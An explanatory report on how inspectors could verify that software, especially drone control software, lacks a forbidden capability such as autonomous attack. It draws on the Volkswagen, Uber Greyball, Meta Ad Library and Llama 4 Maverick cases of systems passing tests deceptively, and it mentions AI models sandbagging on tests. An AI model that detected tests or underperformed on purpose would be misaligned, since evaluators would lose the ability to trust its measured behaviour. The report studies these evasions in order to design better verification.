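# Inspecting Software Whose Capabilities Can Be Changed or Hidden During Verification

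## Why is a capability that lives in software hard to inspect?

Some rules limit what a machine is able to do, as well as what its owner does with it. A treaty might ban weapons that can pick their own targets, and a law or contract might ban AI systems that can help someone build a weapon. A forbidden ability of this kind is called a restricted capability. An inspector checks that the system lacks it, and the inspected party, who built or runs the system, grants the access. Inspectors have long done such work on tanks and missiles, but software poses an additional difficulty because the inspected party can change it quickly, with no visible mark on the machine, and change it back once the inspector has gone.

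A treaty could allow armed drones that a person aims and fires by remote control but forbid drones that select and attack targets themselves. No such treaty exists yet. According to the Associated Press article *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Such a rule would be hard to verify because two drones from the same production line, with the same camera, computer and explosive charge, could differ only in whether their software waits for a human command before attacking. Only the drone that waits would be legal, and the difference may be one setting. Autonomous attack is here a software-defined capability, which means it depends on code, settings or the trained part of an AI model rather than on visible hardware.

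Weapons in use already come close to this. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian pilot who chose a building, toggled a switch and let a drone called Bumblebee finish the attack alone, which it did after losing its radio link. The same article describes Underdog, a small module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells for use on other makers' drones. Early modules could steer a drone through the last 400 metres to a target the pilot had chosen. The fifth version of the software extended that distance to 2,000 metres, a change nobody could have seen by looking at the outside of the drone.

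A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist and peace researcher Jürgen Altmann (2024) points out that the ability to carry weapons is visible in bomb bays, machine guns and hard points, the mounts under a wing or fuselage from which weapons hang. Inspectors can confirm that these are absent by visiting bases and watching manoeuvres, as they did under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Altmann would prefer this ban but thinks it is too late for one, since around 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon. The remaining option is to distinguish permitted drones from banned ones by their control software.

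Altmann gives two reasons why inspectors cannot certify in advance that a drone is incapable of autonomous attack. Armed forces would refuse inspections of their control software as much too intrusive. Even if they allowed an inspection and it found nothing wrong, the owner could upload a version with autonomous attack soon afterwards.

The refusal is a political obstacle, so it can change. In *AI Verification*, Matthew Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes a narrower inspection that a military might tolerate. Inspectors would read only the subsystem that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from. Fuel management and other irrelevant parts would stay closed. If the commands can come only from parts that inspectors have read and found free of AI, inspectors can conclude that no AI controls the weapon.

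The upload problem is worse because even full access to the code doesn't solve it. Mittelsteadt also accepts that an inspection gives certainty only in the very short term. An inspector who reads every line of a drone's code on Monday can't know what it will be able to do after an upload on Tuesday. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) notes that the change can be tiny. If a drone finds, tracks and ranks targets by itself and waits only for a "go" signal, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". A remotely controlled drone with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only a new program.

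### Four ways to pass and three claims to establish

An inspected party that wants to keep autonomous attack available and still pass has roughly four ways of doing so.

- It removes the function before the inspection and restores it later. The inspector's finding is correct and soon out of date.
- It leaves the function in place but inactive during the test. Someone may have switched it off, or the program may react to some sign that distinguishes a test from ordinary use. In this case the finding is just wrong.
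- It shows the inspector another copy. The examined drone is clean, and the rest of the fleet runs something else.
- It has not installed the function at all but can add it quickly, because a finished version sits on a server or a supplier sells one.

No single remedy covers all of these problems. Longer and more varied tests may reveal an inactive function, but they are useless if the inspector has the wrong drone. To detect a swapped copy, the inspector needs a way to confirm that the examined software matches the software in the field. Repeat visits help detect a function that the owner removes before an inspection and restores afterward, provided that the owner cannot predict the visits. If the owner has not yet added a function, the drone may contain no sign of it.

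What the inspector is trying to establish also matters. "This drone complies" can mean that it lacks the capability now, has not used it, or cannot acquire it. One of these can be true without the others. A drone may have attacked on its own last month but lack the function today, or it may carry the function for years without anyone turning it on. Examining the drone mostly provides evidence of what it can do now. The inspector needs records or physical remains to establish what it did in the past. Examining the drone alone cannot establish whether it could acquire the function, because that depends on everything else the owner has or can buy, including programs the inspector has never heard of.

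Drafters therefore have some choice about how hard a rule will be to check. To verify a ban on possessing autonomous attack capability, inspectors must establish that the capability is absent now and, because software can be uploaded quickly, get some assurance that it will not be added later. To verify a rule that a human must control every attack, they need only establish whether humans controlled past attacks. For this reason, Altmann recommends requiring human control and checking stored records of it after attacks.

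### Why an absence is harder to prove than a presence

All three claims are negative, and negative claims are harder to prove. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, much as it can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. To show that it lacks a capability, a state may have to produce a lot of evidence of different kinds, and the other side may still doubt it.

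A single piece of wreckage can be enough to show that a software capability exists. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people in Ukraine, in what experts believe were the first deaths that Russia caused with no human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Katola reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) that Ukrainian investigators found a commercial Nvidia computing module in the wreckage, with the object-recognition code unencrypted and still readable. That wreck showed that a drone of this type was carrying such software, but even a hundred wrecks without it would not have shown that Russia had none.

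An inspector can prove that a drone can attack on its own by finding one combination of settings and circumstances in which it does so, but proving that it cannot requires ruling out every combination. A program with 30 independent on/off settings has 2 to the power of 30 configurations, a little over a billion. Testing one per second would take 34 years, and would cover each configuration in only one scene and one kind of weather. Inspectors also have to rule out every possibility to show that an airframe has no bomb bay, but that is manageable because there are only so many places where one could be.

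Beyond the difficulty of inspecting a drone that is in front of the inspector, Harack and colleagues stress the difficulty of ruling out undeclared activity. A state can open a declared site, explain what a declared team does and hand over a declared program, but it has no comparable way to show that no other site, team or program exists. Inspectors usually respond by checking declarations for omissions and inconsistencies. They can also track scarce resources. If a country has a known number of advanced AI chips and its declared work accounts for nearly all of them, it has few left for secret work. This helps with large AI models, which need data centres, but does little for drones, whose attack software in Ukraine often runs on off-the-shelf microcomputers such as the Raspberry Pi. Harack and colleagues are fairly hopeful about verifying AI agreements in general, but name detailed rules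 for mobile AI-enabled devices such as weapons as the notable exception.

Computer scientists have methods for proving that a program will never do a certain thing, whatever its input, and they call this work verification. Mittelsteadt distinguishes this sense of the word, analysing whether software behaves as expected, from its sense in arms control, which is collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. A proof that a certain program never fires without a human command would be valuable to an inspector, but the inspector would still have to find out whether the drones run that program.

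### Weights, hashes and kinds of access

The part of the drone's software that recognises a tank or a person is usually an AI model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Programmers do not write the weights by hand, and reading them does not reveal what the model will do in the way that reading a short program might. Mittelsteadt goes further, saying that not even the most talented engineers can decipher what machine learning produces. A new file of weights can change what a drone looks for even if every line of the surrounding code stays the same.

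Code and weights are both files, though, and hashing is an easy and very reliable way to tell whether a file has changed. A hash is a short code that a mathematical function computes from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data, and finding two files with the same hash is practically impossible if the function is sound. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common function called SHA-256 turns the 39,808 words of the King James Book of Genesis into a string of 64 characters. An inspector who has examined a drone's software can therefore take away only the hash, leaving the software and its secrets with the owner. If the software gives the same hash a year later, the inspector knows it hasn't changed.

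A hash cannot show whether the software was acceptable to begin with. Inspectors also can't tell from a mismatch what changed, so a repaired fuel gauge and a new attack mode look alike. A match applies only to the file that was hashed, which may not be the file the drone is running, or will be running an hour after the check (the time-of-check to time-of-use gap).

How much of this an inspector can do depends on access. With black-box access, the inspector can only send inputs and see outputs. For the drone, that would mean flying it over a range full of decoys and watching what it does. With white-box access, the inspector can also examine code, weights or the computations inside the system. Ben Harack writes in *AI Verification* (2026) that AI companies today mostly give outside evaluators black-box access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not inspect its weights,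 training data or algorithms. The motive is much the same as the one Altmann ascribes to armed forces. Companies fear that competitors will learn what gives them their advantage, and states fear that other states will find weaknesses to exploit.

A drone that cannot attack on its own looks the same from outside as one that can but does not do so during the test. White-box access may let the inspector tell them apart, but it does not help if the inspector is given the wrong drone or the owner changes the software after the inspection.

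### How good does verification have to be?

If verification had to rule out every violation, it would be impossible for software-defined capabilities and for most of what arms control has dealt with in the past. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988 about the treaty on intermediate-range missiles (quoted in Harack et al.). The usual standard comes from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense (cited in Mittelsteadt). Verification is effective if, when the other side breaks the limits "in any militarily significant way", one's own side would detect the violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) applied the same test to New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. Monitoring had to be good enough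 to catch cheating before it brought a strategic advantage.

Inspectors can miss a small violation and still meet Nitze's standard. One illegally modified drone, for example, will not decide a war. Mittelsteadt adds that even a regime that falls short of this standard can do some good, since a government that is unsure whether it will get caught may decide not to cheat.

Verification has to detect violations early, which is harder when the capability lives in software. A country that wants many more missiles than a treaty allows has to build, move and base them, and each step gives the other side a chance to notice. But if a country can convert one drone with a software update, it can send the same update to ten thousand, and the violation may go from negligible to significant overnight.

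Uploading a program is quick, but Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a militarily potent autonomous weapon would probably need extensive development and testing under autonomous control, on a scale that is difficult to hide. They therefore expect national intelligence to reveal any prohibited activity large enough to be a significant strategic threat. This still seems plausible for swarms meant to destroy major weapon systems, but it looks weaker than it did in 2013 for cheap drones that hunt vehicles or people. NORDA Dynamics was founded in 2024 and had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025. Pilots still choose each target, so the modules provide a fair part of the forbidden capability but not all of it. One of the tests that The New York Times watched took place among farm fields in western Ukraine, with a van, a quadcopter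 and an employee driving an S.U.V. for the drone to chase.

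## What happened when inspected systems behaved differently under test?

No treaty limits drone software yet, so the evidence on how such inspections go wrong comes from civilian life. The four cases involve diesel cars, a ride-hailing app, a database of advertisements and a ranking of AI models. In each, the people checking saw something better than ordinary users got. The cases differ a lot in seriousness. Volkswagen broke the law and admitted it, while Meta denies having misled anyone.

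### Volkswagen's diesel engines

US law limits how much nitrogen oxide, a common air pollutant, a car may emit. Before a model goes on sale, a car has to pass a test on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn. The driver follows a fixed speed profile, which in the main US test covers 11 miles in about 31 minutes. The profile is public so that anyone can repeat the test, but Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* (2017) that this also tells carmakers exactly what a test looks like.

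Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University made the first good measurements outside the laboratory. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), they fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five Californian routes, through cities, on highways and in the hills. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the second car averaged six times the limit. Yet the first two cars passed the official test in the State of California's laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, about half the limit or less.

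The study did not accuse anyone of cheating, and it warned against drawing general conclusions from three vehicles. It also left out the makes of the cars, though WVU Today (2015), the university's news service, later identified the two worst as Volkswagens. The caution was reasonable because emissions can differ between the laboratory and the road for innocent reasons. For example, hills raised emissions, and so did the periodic self-cleaning of one car's soot filter. The measurements showed that the cars were dirty on the road but did not establish the cause.

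According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests. The admission came after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's regulator had demanded an explanation. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September, sixteen months after the date on the university's report. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reported that the notice covered about 482,000 cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected when a car was being tested and turned on the full emission controls only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

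Contag and colleagues then examined the engine software to see how the function worked and how widely Volkswagen had used it. Broadly, the software compared the trip so far with known test profiles and relaxed some emission controls if it matched none of them. The researchers wrote a program to search for such comparisons. It successfully analysed 924 versions of the software and found the function in 406, of which 333 had at least one profile switched on. Bosch had written the software, and the carmakers set its parameters. Bosch's documentation gives the function an innocuous name, "acoustic condition". A few versions dated December 2014, after California had begun to investigate, contained an extra check to separate tests from ordinary driving.

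### Uber's Greyball

Uber started operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit. City officers checked on the company by ordering rides as customers would. On 5 December, one officer booked four Uber rides at a concert hall within half an hour, and the driver cancelled every time, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017). Uber had marked the officers' accounts with a tool called Greyball, while other customers could get a ride. Fortune (2017) reports that the company identified officials from clues such as their behaviour in the app and their payment details, and showed them a fake version of the app with "ghost cars".

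Of the four cases, this is the only one in which the inspectors noticed during the check that something was wrong. According to Willamette Week (2017), it was obvious to them in 2014 that Uber was evading them, but they did not know how. They found out more than two years later, in March 2017, when The New York Times described Greyball with the help of current and former employees. Within a week, Uber said it would stop using the tool against officials.

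Uber then admitted to Portland that it had marked 17 accounts, 16 of which the city identified as belonging to officials, and that Greyball had blocked 29 ride requests over two weeks. It was harder to find out whether the evasion had continued after Uber received its permit in April 2015, but the city could compare inspections in town with those at the airport. In town, officers ordered cars through the app, so Uber could have sent its best drivers if it recognised their accounts. At the airport, officers walked up to cars in a waiting area, so the app didn't affect which drivers they met. If Uber was still singling out inspectors, drivers in town should have done better than drivers at the airport.

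Officers had carried out more than 3,500 field inspections of taxis and ride-hailing cars since April 2015, and drivers failed at similar rates and for similar reasons in both settings. The bureau found no sign of continued evasion, but did not treat this as proof that there had been none. The comparison would have missed any evasion that didn't involve the choice of driver. It is still a good design, and it was cheap because it relied mostly on inspections the city was already doing.

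The bureau also surveyed 60 other regulators. Of the 17 that answered, seven had suspected a ride-hailing company of using such software and four said they had evidence. Portland imposed no fine, according to Reuters' *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017). Firstpost reports that the US Department of Justice opened a criminal investigation.

### Meta's Ad Library

In 2024 Japanese regulators were angry about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, many of them with fake celebrity endorsements. Meta, which owns both platforms, feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Regulators were looking for scam ads in the Ad Library, a database of the platforms' ads that anyone can search by keyword, and what they found could influence whether Japan imposed this rule.

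On 31 December 2025, Reuters reported from internal documents how Meta had responded to pressure to crack down on scam ads in Japan (the full story is in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, 2026). Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people there used to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. After a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose a verification rule. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for".

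Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says there is nothing misleading about this. Meta deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so by his account fewer scams in the library means fewer scams overall. The deletions presumably saved some people in Japan from losing money. But regulators were using their searches as a sample, which is informative about the remaining ads only if the company treats both alike. Meta was cleaning up the searches it expected regulators to make, so the count could fall to zero while scams with other wording stayed online. The purpose is also fairly plain from the documents, which refer to making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

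Stone's better evidence is the drop in user reports of scams, which fell by half in a year, because that figure does not depend on anyone's search terms. But it comes from Meta and combines reports from all its countries.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses the Ad Library as its example of what can go wrong when a company sees an auditor's queries, and proposes hiding the real queries among many others. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little to understand and limit scam ads (Help Net Security, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*, 2026). Meta rejects the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its annual turnover. The reported findings do not mention the searches in Japan.

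### Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena is a website that ranks AI models by votes from visitors, who see answers from two models side by side and choose the one they prefer. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and announced that it had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Meta released a different version of the model from the one that earned the score. Users noticed that the downloadable model lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the answers on the site, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on. The Decoder (2025) found that the ranked version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers. LMArena ranked the released version below several older models, including GPT-4o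 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

Meta had partly disclosed this. Its launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces, attributes the score to "an experimental chat version", and the model's name on LMArena ended in "Experimental". LMArena replied, in a statement Willison also quotes, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena said that Meta's reading of the site's policy did not match what it expected from companies, and it tightened the rules.

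Both accounts can be true. Meta disclosed that the versions differed, but in words that many people read as describing the product they could download. This is the weakest of the four cases of deception, but it comes closest to the problem of an inspector who examines one drone while the rest of the fleet runs different software. Voters could not have learned from the answers they saw that the public would get a different model. The difference came out quickly because Meta had published the weights, so anyone could run the released version and compare. When a model runs only on the company's own servers, outsiders have to look for statistical differences between its answers.

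### What gave them away

Two of the cases came to light because someone compared test results with behavior in ordinary use. The university researchers drove the cars, and users tried the released version of Maverick. Neither group needed the company's permission, which is a big advantage of this method. Its weakness is that it shows a difference but not the cause. In the diesel case, the cause emerged only after pressure from regulators and a confession.

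Greyball and the Ad Library clean-up became public through people and documents inside the companies. Such evidence is much better for establishing causes and intentions, since it can include the company's own description of what it was trying to do. But inspectors cannot control when a leak happens, and Portland waited more than two years for one, even though its officers already knew that something was wrong.

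Any list of this kind leaves out undetected cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often inspected parties avoid detection. There is some reason to think the undetected share was large for cars. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments road-tested almost 150 diesel models. According to the University of Michigan, about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and the average was more than six times the standard. Not all of these were hidden defeat devices, and the carmakers said the law allowed what their software was doing. Contag and colleagues also found a different function, based on a timer, in the Fiat 500X, and believe they were the first to identify it publicly.

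The four known cases were also unusually easy to expose, because ordinary use of the products displays the behaviour that the check missed. Cars pollute in public every day, and millions of people use Uber, Facebook and AI models. Inspectors enforcing a ban on autonomous attack would not have this advantage, since a drone's owner could leave the function switched off until a war.

### Forbidding the function itself

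US law bans the software function that produced Volkswagen's excess emissions, as well as the emissions themselves. The EPA classes such a function as a defeat device, which it defines as any device that makes the emission controls less effective "under conditions which may reasonably be expected" in normal driving. The definition has exceptions for starting the engine, for emergency vehicles and for preventing accidents. It also exempts conditions that the official test already substantially includes, since the test then measures their effect.

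A device meets the definition if it makes the controls work less well in normal driving and no exception applies. Nobody has to prove that the manufacturer intended to fool a test. ICCT (2016), a comparison by the International Council on Clean Transportation, which commissioned the university's road tests, finds that European law allows exceptions under effectively the same conditions as US law. The two differ mainly in disclosure and penalties. A manufacturer applying for US approval must list every auxiliary emission control device, state what it senses and justify it. If a device is undeclared, regulators can prove a violation without settling whether it might have qualified for an exception. The exceptions caused more trouble in Europe, where they were the carmakers' main defence when their models did badly on the road.

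Regulators changed the tests too. Within days of the notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). Europe added road tests to the approval of new models, which a European Commission working group was already preparing before the scandal broke (ICCT, 2014). Traffic and hills vary from trip to trip, so a car's software has more trouble recognising a road test than a fixed half-hour on a dynamometer. A road test also measures emissions in actual driving, which the law is meant to limit. ICCT's later paper *Catching defeat devices* describes a seven-step method of testing a car for suspicious changes in its emission controls without reading any code.

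### Would such a rule work for other software?

Copying the diesel rule directly would probably fail for most other software. An emission control system has a clear baseline, which is how well it cleans the exhaust when fully switched on. There are also few good reasons for it to work less well on one trip than on another, so the law can list them. But most software adapts to circumstances all the time. An AI assistant may reasonably answer a child and a doctor differently. Greyball was part of a wider Uber programme for excluding people the company thought were misusing its service, and many businesses need something similar. A drone's weapon might stay locked over a training range for safety, and an inspector is likely to test it there.

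A ban on behaving differently under test would therefore catch a lot of innocent software. Narrower rules look more promising. Portland adopted one in April 2015, when it prohibited ride-hailing companies from denying or blocking city officials on their apps. Companies could still treat customers differently for other reasons. The audit later recommended fines, suspension or loss of the permit for any attempt to deceive officials. A second rule could require the tested version to be the one in use, which would have covered Maverick. Regulators could also extend the American duty to declare and justify each exception, at least where programmers have written the conditions into code.

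Declaration would work less well for the trained part of an AI model. A developer can list the conditions in its own code, but the weights contain no such list. A model may also perform below its real ability on a test (sandbagging) without anyone having told it to, so the developer may not know there is anything to declare.

None of these rules would have stopped the clean-up of the Ad Library, because Meta showed regulators the same library as everyone else and deleted the ads for all users. The remedy there is a better sample, drawn from searches that Meta cannot predict.

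The United States banned defeat devices throughout the years Volkswagen used them, but enforcing the ban was a separate problem. Regulators measured exhaust on a dynamometer, where the cars ran clean, while the defeat device was in the engine software.

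## Can an inspector find a forbidden function by reading the code?

Reading the code can work. Contag and colleagues found the diesel cars' test-recognition function by examining the engine software, although they knew what to look for.

Knowing which rule the code may be breaking helps a reviewer a great deal. The AI company Anthropic measured this with 21 known logic bugs (places where a program breaks a rule it should follow) in older versions of four open-source projects. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs from the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers also told it the rule. An inspector also has a rule to check, but "no attack without a human command" is probably vaguer than the rules the researchers supplied.

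These figures probably overstate somewhat how well a model can find a hidden function by reading code. The newer models recognised most of the bugs disclosed before 2025 without seeing any code, so they may have found some of them from memory. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, the later Claude Mythos 5.2 found five from the source code alone. All 21 bugs were also presumably accidental, whereas an inspected party that wants to hide a function can write code that a reader is likely to overlook.

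People also miss things for a long time, even in code that anyone can read. IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic's AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026) reports Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an earlier model had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that a forbidden function is absent. To establish that, an inspector needs a proof.

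### No checker works for every program

No tool can determine, for every program, whether it can ever fire a weapon without a command. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no general procedure can decide whether any given program has a particular behaviour, unless every program has that behaviour or none does.

The reason is fairly simple in outline. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for one behaviour, sending a fire signal. Take any program that has nothing to do with weapons, and add a last line that sends the signal. The new program fires if the original eventually finishes, and never fires if the original runs forever. The checker would therefore reveal, for any program at all, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so the perfect checker cannot exist either. (Strictly, the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no drone has. But going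 through every possible state of a real computer's memory is out of the question.)

Inspection can still work, because the theorem concerns a single method that has to work on all programs, while an inspector has to deal with only one. Many programs are easy to check. For example, a competent reader can confirm that a 200-line program sends the fire signal in just one place, directly after checking for the operator's command.

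A checker can also get around the theorem by rejecting whatever it cannot settle. The operating system Linux does this with small programs that users want to run inside its core. A component called the eBPF verifier admits a program only if it can establish that the program is safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. A treaty could use the same approach by requiring the inspected party to write its weapon-control software so that a checker can approve it. Unclear code would fail, and the inspected party, which is able to rewrite it, would be responsible for doing so. The checker itself also has to be correct, and Anthropic's researchers found a previously undisclosed bug in the eBPF verifier too.

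### From source code to the program that runs

Engineers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, the instructions a chip carries out. An inspector can learn about the drone from the source only if the machine code on board came from that source and the compiler translated it faithfully.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why it is hard to confirm that a compiler has translated source code faithfully. A compiler can add behaviour that the source code doesn't contain. Compilers are programs too, and engineers usually build a new version with an older one, so a tampered compiler can pass the tampering on to its successors. An inspector could then read the source code of both the program and the compiler and find nothing wrong with either.

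Reproducible builds help inspectors check that the machine code came from the right source. A build is reproducible if the same source code, compiler and settings always produce the same machine code, bit for bit. Many builds are not, because the compiler records details such as the date or a folder name in its output. Once engineers have removed these differences, inspectors can use their own computer to compile the source they have read and compare the result with the file from the drone. If the two match, the file came from that source, but a compiler designed to insert hidden code could have added the same code to both.

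To test the compiler, Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, uses a second compiler that has nothing to do with the first. The method has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This gives a new copy of the suspect compiler. Its machine code will look different, because a different tool produced it, but it should behave in the same way.
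2. Use the new copy to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler's own machine code. Two compilers that behave in the same way should produce the same output, so the files should match bit for bit.

If they match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless someone has tampered with both compilers in the same way. Such tampering is unlikely if the inspecting state brings the second compiler. Somebody still has to read the suspect compiler's source code, because a match doesn't show that the source is harmless.

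Inspectors can avoid relying on the compiler by proving properties of the machine code itself. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for a complete Linux program on the x86 chips that most PCs use. Zellic, Leip's company, believes it is the first such proof published.

### What a proof covers

In formal verification, engineers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do or must never do, and then prove that the program satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker checks every step. The inspector doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because a wrong proof will not pass. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes this point about AI models, whose invalid proofs the checker rejects. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a service on the same principle, in which untrusted parties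 do the hard work of analysing machine code and a small trusted component checks their results. This approach suits arms control well because the inspected state could write the proof, and the inspecting state would only have to run the checker.

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. It has about 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). Its developers proved that it does what its specification requires. *It's Time* (2016) notes that the proofs extend to the machine code and also cover isolation, meaning the kernel keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

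This took 20 person-years, according to *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017), or about two lines of code per working day. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) gives a lower figure of around 11 person-years for some 200,000 lines of proof. That figure probably leaves out the time the team spent building general tools first.

The proof also rests on assumptions. *HYDRA* (2017), a seL4-based design for checking devices remotely, lists them. The hardware must work as specified and must not have been tampered with. The start-up code and assembly code must be correct. Other devices must not write to memory without going through the kernel, and no information may leak through timing. These assumptions are reasonable for engineers who want to avoid their own mistakes, but harder for an inspector to accept. The inspected party builds the hardware and writes the start-up code,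 so the inspector has to check each assumption too.

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, and the proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). No one needs to read them, because a program called Rocq has checked them.

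EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude turned 239 of the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications. Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V chip, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model in place of Linux. They do not rule out other kinds of bug.

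Within those limits, a proof is far stronger than a test. RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language article *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that one bug the project found, in an image decoder, needed about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory to appear. Random testing is unlikely to find such a case, and a deliberately hidden function could have a much rarer trigger.

But proving that a program does not crash does not prove that it will not attack. A program could satisfy all 239 specifications and still choose its own targets. Claude could work from the fuzz tests to decide what to prove, but nobody has an equivalent for autonomous attack. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. This seems right, and it is a bigger problem for inspectors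 than for most users of these methods, because the two sides would have to agree on the specification.

A first attempt at a specification for the drone might be that the weapon fires only if a message with the operator's digital signature has arrived in the last ten seconds. Engineers could probably prove this for a small weapon controller. The proof would establish that a signed message had arrived, but not that a person had sent it. A computer on the ground that held the operator's key could send the same message, so inspectors would also have to look at the ground station.

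A proof's assumptions can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified compression program and found a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". An inspector offered a verified system should ask which property the proof covers, for which inputs, and what it assumes.

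### Opening only the part that fires

Careful reading and formal proofs work best on small programs, and armed forces want inspectors to see as little code as possible. In 2021, Mittelsteadt proposed a narrower inspection that would help with both problems. The states first agree which functions a human must control and which subsystems carry them out. They then divide the machine into zones.

Most subsystems stay closed to inspectors. Mittelsteadt calls these quarantine zones, and inspectors assume that all of them contain AI, so the two sides don't have to argue about what is inside. The subsystems around a critical function become verification zones, where inspectors may examine the code and hardware. The owner knows in advance which subsystems will be open, so it can keep secret technology out of them.

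A checkpoint is a small piece of software between an open zone and the rest of the machine. Every command into the zone must pass through it, and it blocks commands from any sender not on its list. Its code could be short enough for an inspector to understand completely or for engineers to verify formally. Designers can also separate zones physically. If no wire or radio link connects the target-recognition computer to the weapon, nothing on that computer can fire it.

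Take a drone that carries a missile. The unit that releases the missile is in an open zone, while target recognition, navigation and fuel management are closed. The inspector confirms that the release unit contains no AI, then works backwards along every route by which a command to fire could reach it. The conclusion depends on where those routes lead:

- Every route may start at a radio receiver in an open zone and pass through a checkpoint that accepts only the operator's commands. In that case, no AI on board can fire the missile, and the drone complies.
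- At least one route may start in a closed zone, such as the main flight computer. The inspector then cannot confirm that the drone complies. This is not evidence of a violation, since the flight computer may only be passing on the operator's commands, but the doubt remains until the owner opens that part or reroutes the commands.
- The checkpoint may accept target coordinates from a closed navigation system but refuse any command to fire from it. Mittelsteadt calls this a "centaur checkpoint". A human decides whether to fire, and an AI may decide at what.

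Whether the centaur design complies depends on the rule. If the AI can change the coordinates after the operator has approved the attack, the operator has little control over the attack. The checkpoint could prevent this by tying each approval to one set of coordinates.

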